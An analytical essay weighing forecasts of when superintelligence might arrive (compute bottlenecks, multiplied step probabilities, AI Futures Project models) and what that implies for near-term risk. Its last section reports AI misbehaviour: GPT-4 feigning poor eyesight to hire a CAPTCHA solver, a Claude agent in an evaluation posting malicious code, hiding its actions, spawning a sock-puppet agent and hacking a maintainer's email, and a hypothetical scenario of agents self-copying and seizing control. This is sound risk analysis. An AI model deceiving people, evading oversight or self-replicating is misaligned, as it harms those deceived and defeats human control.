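One reason to expect a bottleneck in AI-driven research is that experiments take time. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks developing an idea and two weeks testing it. If AI could develop the idea instantly, each cycle would still take two weeks, so research would be only twice as fast. A laboratory can run more tests in parallel only if it has enough chips.

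In the r model with Tadepalli's exponents, doubling labour without adding compute counts as only 0.55 of a doubling in research input, which lowers an r of 1.3 to about 0.7 (1.3 × 0.55). Research in the same field could therefore speed up if experiment compute kept pace with labour, and slow down if it did not.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Both inputs then double when software efficiency doubles, and r returns to 1.3. However, some algorithms may only prove useful at a large scale. Researchers would have to test these on large models, so using less compute for small tests would not help much.

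Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more limited lesson from Anthropic's acceleration. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now considers the first stage much stronger than he did before. He argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views about the second stage, which hold that labour achieves almost nothing unless compute speeds up too. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and he thinks an intelligence explosion "still could go either way".

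His point about the strongest views assumes that growth in compute had not sped up. If Anthropic did raise its experiment compute along with its labour, as Tadepalli argues, the evidence against a bottleneck is weaker. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

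AI researchers disagreed about this even before the recent acceleration. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies. Company researchers know more about how their laboratories work, but they may also be inclined to see their own work as momentous.

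In ten of the interviews, researchers brought up the conflict between using scarce chips to serve customers and using them for research. One said that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company short of chips might keep its best research models for itself. That would give research more compute, at least for a while. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on closely related topics, so the sample is not representative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts were also divided on how likely a dramatic acceleration was.

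### Choosing better experiments

AI can ease a shortage of compute by choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so a model's programming skill doesn't affect its score. Compute is limited to the equivalent of 40 hours on one H100 chip, and real time to 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts took part, with at least two attempting each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

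The best of the twenty AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, matched that baseline's results with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the average cost per expert attempt. It could do with 10 hours of chip time what would take an expert 23. The 95% interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead over the best experts may be small. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. If that continued for a year, the same chips would support 16 times as much useful experimentation.

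The models' final scores did not accelerate in this way and kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right, because in a field with steep diminishing returns, a slightly better score may take several times as much compute. But in that case, the three-month doubling overstates how quickly the models' results are improving.

The experiments were also small. An H100 can perform at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in forty hours, while the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, about 700,000 times as much. TasteVal therefore can't show whether AI chooses well when a single test uses thousands of chips for weeks, which is where a shortage of compute would matter most.

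TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, and AI seems to be worse at choosing one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models decide which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give.

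*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and propose what to study next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with work published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test rewards AI for predicting what people would do, so an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would count as a miss. Even so, the results suggest that people will have to keep setting the direction for a while, which would slow the loop of AI improving AI without stopping it.

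### Slow fabs and the room for better software

The case for a bottleneck is strongest for chip factories. AI might diagnose a manufacturing defect in minutes, but engineers would still wait weeks for a new test wafer to reach the end of the line. ASML expects AI to change chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. As the only maker of EUV machines, it knows better than almost anyone how slowly the industry changes. But the change could come sooner if AI becomes much more capable in the meantime, and ASML has no special insight into whether it will.

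If ASML is right, AI will do little to increase the number of chips before the late 2030s. Better chip designs could help sooner. If AI doubled the rate at which chips become more efficient, Forethought's 200-fold gain would take six years instead of twelve. But neither of these loops is necessary if better software can produce superintelligence on the chips that companies can already make.

Forethought estimates that software could eventually improve about a trillionfold. That would take 25 years at the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for algorithms. A millionfold improvement would be enough to cut the highest cost of human-level work based on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimate from $2.74 million an hour to $2.74.

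The estimate is very speculative, because nobody can measure the efficiency of undiscovered algorithms. Human learning does show that some improvement is possible, since a child learns language from less than a hundred-thousandth of the text used to train a large language model. But that difference of five orders of magnitude is in data, and it doesn't prove that an equal saving in compute is possible. It is even weaker evidence for a saving of all twelve orders of magnitude.

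Automating AI research could bring superintelligence much sooner, even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress didn't keep accelerating. Work that would take people 30 years would then take 10 to 15 once AI took over. To defend a wait of many decades, a sceptic has to argue either that AI won't be able to take over most of the research for a very long time, or that the remaining work is so large, or so dependent on slow physical experiments, that it would take decades even at this speed.

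## From a list of hard steps to a probability and a date

A forecaster has to turn these difficulties into numbers to say when superintelligence will arrive. One way is to list the steps that remain, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances together. Another is to measure how fast AI is improving and work out when it will reach a given level. The best-known forecasts of the two kinds are decades apart, partly because they predict different milestones.

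### Ten steps and 0.4%

In June 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published the most explicit list of steps. They name ten things that must happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, and they estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | technical | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | technical | 40% |
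| An hour of human-level work costs less than $25 | technical | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | technical | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | technical | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | disruption | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | disruption | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | disruption | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | disruption | 90% |
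| A depression doesn't derail progress | disruption | 95% |
| **All ten** | | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.06%, and the chance of avoiding all five disruptions is 37.7%. The fifth step depends on funding for fabs and power plants as well as on engineering.

Sanders later explained that the 60% is the chance that by 2043 AI can learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and compute. Learning speed is a separate step because AGI could arrive too late to be trained by 2043. If it arrived in 2038, developers would have only about four years to train it for nearly every job, and some jobs take people a decade to learn. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but Sanders struggled to imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children. The 16% comes from combining guesses about how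 much compute an AGI would need and how cheap compute will get.

Each disruption figure is the chance that an event such as a war or a depression won't delay transformative AGI past 2043, either because it doesn't happen or because its effects are too small. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a depression within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance that it would cause such a delay, if one happens, at 50%, so they count a 5% chance of derailment. AI itself could also cause a delay if an expensive superintelligent system warned people to slow down.

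### Where the multiplication can go wrong

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so multiplying ten conditional probabilities is valid even if the steps are correlated. But the forecast can still be too low if the conditional probabilities are underestimated, or if transformative AGI could arrive without some of the steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He warns that with enough stages, people can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happened.

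People tend to underestimate the probability of the later steps because it is hard to imagine a world where several unlikely things have already happened. To estimate the chip and power step, a forecaster has to imagine AI that learns any job faster than a person, works for less than $25 an hour and can use good, cheap robots. A company could use such AI to build fabs and earn a fortune from each fab. A 46% chance of massive growth in chips and power seems low for that world.

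Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and say they assumed much faster construction than today's, without which their estimate would have been substantially lower. Sanders added that AI can't help build the chips needed for its own training. He put the training of an early AGI at 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, and people would have to build most of the capacity for that first. This is a good reply if training really takes that much, but even the low end of his range is fifteen times the largest training run that some forecasters think is possible by 2030. The range seems to come from the same high estimate of the brain's computing power that makes the cost step so unlikely.

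Correlation between steps changes the chance that they all succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI needs little compute. If it needs little, the cost step and the chip step each have a 90% chance of success, and if it needs a lot, each has a 10% chance. Each step has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those figures gives 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 41% (½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1²). Learning that the cost step had succeeded should raise the estimate for the chip step from 50% to 82%.

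Christiano's main objection was that several of the steps aren't strictly necessary, since success in one area can make up for failure in another. He compared the method to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that the total is above average is 50%, but someone who required all five numbers to be above average would estimate that chance at 1/32, or about 3%. Better algorithms can make up for worse chips in the same way. If AGI arrived early, it wouldn't have to learn faster than people, because ten years is enough for a person to learn most skills and an AI can then copy what it has learned. Christiano later withdrew part of this criticism, because the cost step does allow for algorithms that are far more efficient than the brain.

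The list also includes five unexpected setbacks but no unexpected advances. One critic added three possible advances: an international race to build AGI, breakthroughs by an AGI that is brilliant but expensive, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of making up for everything else that was missing, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. Even 1% may be too high, because a single event would have to make up for missing algorithms, robots and chips. Still, Sanders agreed that including such events is very reasonable and gives a much higher probability.

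He also accepted that the war estimate might be too pessimistic. It assumes that an invasion of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's AI chips, but if chip production had already grown massively, much more of it would probably be outside Taiwan.

But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly defended their method. They said that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, and that their one strong assumption was that AI would run on ordinary transistors made in expensive fabs. They invited critics to put in their own numbers, and predicted that critics would find it difficult to get a probability above 10%.

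### Recomputing the product

| Change to the technical steps | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms certain | 0.7% |
| Fast learning certain | 1.0% |
| Cost below $25 certain | 2.5% |
| Robots certain | 0.7% |
| Chips and power certain | 0.9% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and cost all certain | 10.4% |
| All five at 80% | 12.4% |
| All five at 90% | 22.3% |
| All five certain | 37.7% |

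No single step explains the low result, although cost matters most. Treating any one step as certain still leaves the total at 2.5% or less. But someone moderately optimistic about all five gets more than 10%, and 80% for each step no longer seems unreasonable.

Evidence since 2023 supports raising four of the five probabilities. AI can now learn an unfamiliar game in few moves and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, so 90% for algorithms by 2043 seems fair. Learning from slow feedback in the real world remains difficult, but developers have sixteen years left, so the probability for that step is perhaps 70%. The cost step should also be about 70%, because Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute would already put an hour of work well below $25 at full speed. The probability for robots can stay at 60%.

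If the cost step succeeds because AGI needs little compute, the chip step becomes much easier. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the chips that exist at the end of 2026 could do the work of about 220 million full-time employees. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 16 times as many chips. If the total grew 1.9-fold a year, reaching that number would take a little over four years, or about eight if the chips ran at a tenth of their full speed. Allowing for power shortages and possible error in the estimate, 80% is a reasonable probability for the chip step.

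With these figures, the technical steps multiply to 21%, and the total is 8%. The total should probably be higher, because Sanders's disruption figures assume that transformative AGI would arrive close to the deadline, if at all. A three-year delay would push AGI past the deadline if it was due in 2041, but not if it was due in 2033. If the chance of avoiding derailment were 60% instead of 38%, the total would be about 13%. These are rough judgements, but they show that updating the inputs can raise the result twenty- or thirtyfold without changing the list of steps.

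Superintelligence wouldn't have to be cheap or have a robot body, and removing those two steps from the original calculation gives 4.2%. If it could also run on chips that companies already have, the figure would be 9.0%. But an AI much better than the best humans may need better algorithms than transformative AGI does, which would lower the 60% probability for that step.

### How the AI Futures Project came to expect 2027

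The AI Futures Project measures how much AI already helps with programming and research, and calculates when that help will be enough to replace people, instead of listing the missing inventions.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027 because the team thought that was the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028, before publication, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s.

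The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming.

In 2026, the forecast dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI's time horizons had been doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

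In August the project added a simpler method. Let u be how many times faster AI makes programmers today, and U how many times faster it would make them at the point where it could replace them. If the gain over working without AI grows exponentially, the wait is

months = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's estimates as 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for the doubling time. The gain has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April. The date would be September 2027 if that figure were right, and May 2030 if the true speed-up were only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo considered about the lowest plausible value. These two dates are less than three years apart, but both assume that the exponential growth continues.

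The project's full model combined this method with two others, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, though Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought. Their overall forecasts in August also had very wide ranges:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
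|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland expected an automated coder within four years but also saw a 10% chance that it would take more than 44, which his median alone would not show.

In November METR published its assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given this less than a 4% chance. They now tried several ways to forecast when AI could replace the best human AI researchers:

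- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gave late 2027.
- Extending what staff said about how much AI sped up their own work gave mid-2028.
- A simple model by Davidson gave some time in 2027, if better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion.

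They also used their full model, which they run many times with different assumptions. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those runs reached the milestone by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, that date was later, because the speed-up in the remaining runs was growing more slowly.

Discarding the runs that don't fit the evidence is reasonable, but here it leaves only a small and unusual group. A model that gave the present situation less than a 4% chance probably has a fault, and the remaining runs may share it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. One likely cause is that in December 2025 the project lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before programming was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that this speed-up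 was already large.

The agreement between the simpler methods' dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on information from Anthropic. If the company's figures are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together. The ten steps have a similar problem, since one estimate of the brain's compute affects both cost and chips.

Tadepalli doubts the staff reports in particular, which had reached a twelvefold gain by October. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would trade for access to the latest AI, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute. By his calculation, that implies a gain of only about 1.3-fold. But OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with an older model,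 GPT-5.2, so the answers don't measure what that model already contributed.

### Forecasts of different milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events, when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

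The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The panel's overall estimate therefore reaches even odds in the late 2050s, but includes about a one-in-five chance of AGI within thirteen years.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in November.

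| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, June 2023 | nearly all valuable work, including manual work, for $25 an hour or less | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if this century |
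| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | replaces the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |

An AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still be worse than a good architect or kindergarten teacher at their jobs. In that case the 2027 forecast would be right and the panel's AGI would not have arrived. But the AI Futures Project also gives a substantial chance that AI will match top experts at nearly everything before 2028, which is a harder test than the panel's. The two groups do disagree about that. Timing could explain part of the difference, since the panel answered six months before METR's report.

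The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lower their probability of AGI to account for regulation, war and other disruptions. Without all five disruptions, their estimate is still only 1.06%. The rest of the disagreement is about technology and how much AI has to be able to do.

### Sceptics' predictions that have come due

Few people who argue from difficulty have given dates, and the main forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders won't come due until 2043. But sceptics have predicted some nearer events, and they did very badly on mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost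 everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had predicted this sort of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

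Most respondents to that survey were not committed sceptics, and people who expected rapid progress were wrong too. Todd, who had argued that AGI was quite possible by 2030, gave a mathematical breakthrough of this kind only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Dettmers's suggestion of a plateau in late 2025 also looks wrong.

Sceptics did much better on self-driving cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders record that in 2016, when several large carmakers were promising cars that could drive without supervision by 2021, Allyn-Feuer said this wouldn't happen because the cars would meet too many unusual situations. He was right, and Sanders was also right to expect taxi services to spread slowly, city by city, years before anyone could buy such a car. Christiano, who was much more optimistic about AI in general, guessed in 2017 that the public would be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 American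 cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one, depending on what counts.

These examples fit the pattern in AI's abilities. Sceptics were most wrong about mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and closest to right about a physical task with rare and dangerous exceptions. A few predictions don't establish a rule, but they are a reason to expect a forecast for AI research to come true sooner than one for all human work.

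### Believers' predictions that have come due

Todd also compared forecasts from 2025 with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Leaders of AI companies were usually somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that anything they expected in six months would take six to eighteen months.

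Todd has an interest in showing that critics dismissed forecasts like his too quickly, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the survey respondents made their forecasts before anyone knew the results, and other forecasts show the same error. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert and superforecaster predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This makes the panel's slow forecasts less convincing, though it doesn't prove the panel wrong about 2050, because software tasks with clear answers are a small part of professional work.

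People who expect superintelligence soon have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions in their scenario had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for twelve months into the scenario would happen after about eighteen. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion a few months later than predicted, though its annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

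Lifland and colleagues got a grade of 58–66% by averaging categories of predictions and 75–84% by averaging individual predictions. By August, with more results, they put the pace at 70–90%. They also noted wrong political predictions, since the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

An average can hide a very poor result on the most important prediction. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, AI's contribution to speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The scenario's rapid progress to superintelligence depends on that prediction. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's report. The speed-up went from the scenario's weakest result to one of its best within nine months, which suggests that nobody can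 measure it very well.

The scenario still looks much too fast when judged by the length of real tasks. Naam calculates that it implies time horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI has observed in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's.

Kokotajlo has a longer record to judge. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI through 2026. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), most of its technical predictions held up. He foresaw chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his political and cultural predictions did not come true. Those errors matter for dates beyond 2027, because governments may well decide how fast AI develops after that.

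Earlier forecasts based on computing power underestimated progress in software and so expected human-level AI too late, which bears on the feasibility claim. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had estimated when developers could afford enough compute for human-level AI. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that they were close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real gain was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 243-fold at the actual rate, compared with less than fourfold at the rate they expected.

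Forecasters also tend to change their dates in response to recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks several well-known forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder became about two years earlier in the first eight months of 2026. A date that moved that far in eight months could move back, so his forecast for 2027 needs a wide margin of error in both directions.

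Some useful tests of the sceptical view come well before 2043. Sanders said in 2023 that if self-driving cars could quickly learn the roads and signs of new countries by 2030, he would take it as strong evidence that AGI was closer than he thought. If they still had trouble with crowded car parks, he would expect AGI later.

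## What distance to superintelligence implies for near-term risk

If superintelligence is far off, that is reassuring only about harms that require it. Some of the harms people fear from AI could come from much less capable systems, including some that companies already have.

### What each kind of harm requires

AI can already deceive people and break into computers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed test, although nobody was defending the network. Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, worries about a real attack in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He compares the test to putting experimental self-driving cars on the motorway and hoping that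 one lasts long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if AI companies carry on like this. The difficulty of making better chips or software doesn't lower this risk, because existing AI can already carry out such attacks.

Other harms need better AI than today's, but not transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide existential risks from AI into two groups. In one, AI does ordinary work in bulk until people no longer control their own civilisation. In the other, it performs a single exceptional feat, such as designing a virus that could wipe out humanity. Their 0.4% forecast covers only the bulk work, because a single feat doesn't require AI to be cheap or good at many other tasks.

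Suppose a catastrophic feat takes 20,000 hours of work, about ten years for one full-time expert. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, an AI worker would cost $274,000 an hour, or $5.5 billion for the whole feat. Few companies would pay that for ordinary research, but a government could. The largest AI data centre in the world could run 14 such workers at once, and they would finish in about two months. Of the five technical steps in the forecast, only inventing the algorithms is clearly necessary here. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give that step a 60% chance, and multiplying by their 37.7% chance of avoiding all the disruptions gives about a 23% chance of both by 2043. This is a rough figure, since a feat beyond any human might need better algorithms than human-level work does.

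Human-level AIs could also be dangerous if there were very many of them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that such AIs could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. Their number would depend heavily on how much computation each one needs. Today's chips could run tens of millions of them on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, but only a few hundred on the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates.

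The most extreme risk is a takeover by superintelligence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a definition Paul Christiano gave in a Toronto lecture in November. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require that.

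| Harm | What it requires | Does the feasibility claim lower the near-term risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, fraud and accidents with present AI | nothing new | no |
| One catastrophic act by expensive or uneven AI | much better software in at least one field | only if that software is far off |
| Human-level AI in very large numbers | human-level software and cheap computation | yes, if either is far off |
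| Takeover by superintelligence | software better than the best humans, and enough chips to run it | yes, if an early arrival is very unlikely |

### Would an AI that needs people leave them alone?

Even a superintelligence would run on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in May 2023, the journalist Timothy Lee argued that this dependence gives people a good deal of protection. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he wrote, the internet would soon fail, along with any AI connected to it. He knew of few robots, if any, that could mend an overhead power line or replace a broken server, and those robots would themselves need people to repair them, so an AI that killed everybody would also stop running.

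Some kinds of dependence would matter sooner than others. Without staff, a power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, while the chips in a data centre could keep working for years after the last fab closed. So although the chip industry is probably the hardest part to replace, it gives the least protection in the short run.

Lee also doubts that intelligence alone gives anyone much power. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb, but he couldn't build one alone. Building it took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. An AI with an idea for a weapon would need similar help. Lee finds it hard to imagine many people keeping such a project secret for years out of loyalty to a machine. He thinks any AI takeover would take decades, giving people plenty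 of time to change course.

According to the argument, an AI that still needs people has a good reason not to kill everyone, but this need doesn't give it a reason to leave them in charge. A dictator depends on farmers and electricians and still rules them, and an AI that ruled the people it depended on would meet Christiano's definition of a takeover.

The helpers don't have to be loyal either, because an AI with money could hire people for separate pieces of a project without telling any of them what it was for. Most of the people who worked on the atomic bomb didn't know what they were building. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be a person with poor eyesight.

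*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a more elaborate deception that Christiano described in Toronto. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. When people got in its way, it tried to hide its actions and created a second agent, which posed as a user and supported the request. It also hacked the email of the person who maintained the code. These cases fall far short of a secret weapons project, but they show that AI will sometimes deceive people to get help, without needing long-standing friendships.

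An AI could also take control of infrastructure that people already run. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure, and then overthrow the US government.

The world's AI chips probably can't run billions of copies yet. If each copy needed 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the upper estimate above for one agent running on a leading model, they could run only about 29 million. But that many copies might still be enough if they worked around the clock and coordinated well.

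Lee expects AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure but isn't very alarmed by them. An expert told him that the three most important attacks of the previous fifteen years were a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, an attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and one that shut an American fuel pipeline for several days. Even if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and ten times as damaging, he writes, they would be a nuisance rather than an existential threat. But there would then be 20 a year, and a single attack might leave two million people without power. That would be much worse than a nuisance, though he is right that it wouldn't be an existential threat.

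Lee accepts that capable robots would weaken his argument, and an AI could wait for people to build them. Since he wrote, humanoid robots have begun packing car parts, although repairing a power line in a storm is much harder. He expects people to use the decades before capable robots arrive to protect themselves. They might, but a waiting AI would have good reason to seem helpful, and companies would be making a lot of money from the robots. Lee's proposals are sensible in any case. He wants to keep the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, keep people in control of military drones, and think carefully before giving AI large numbers of robots and self-driving cars.

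### A superintelligence that needs few chips

Both the dependence argument and the hardware part of the feasibility claim are much weaker if superintelligence needs very little compute. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might work like the brain, thinks this is likely. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he agrees with sceptics that language models will never become superintelligent, but he expects another kind of AI to do so, probably in 5 to 25 years, and to need "frighteningly little" compute for training.

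Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, whether it is learning to see, speak or design a machine. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, which is small. And people invented farming, computers and rockets without evolving a new brain for each. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet.

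*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that a single expensive gaming PC from that year could run an AI with human ability at human speed, after a few years of work on making the AI more efficient. The graphics card in such a PC does roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, which is below Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain but well within his range.

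Byrnes makes a bolder estimate for training, expecting the new kind of AI to need less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100 chips running at 40% of full speed could do that in two months. But on Carlsmith's central estimate, a person's brain does fifty times that much computation by age 32. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must compute much less than Carlsmith estimates or the AI must learn far more efficiently than a person. Byrnes says his figures rest largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

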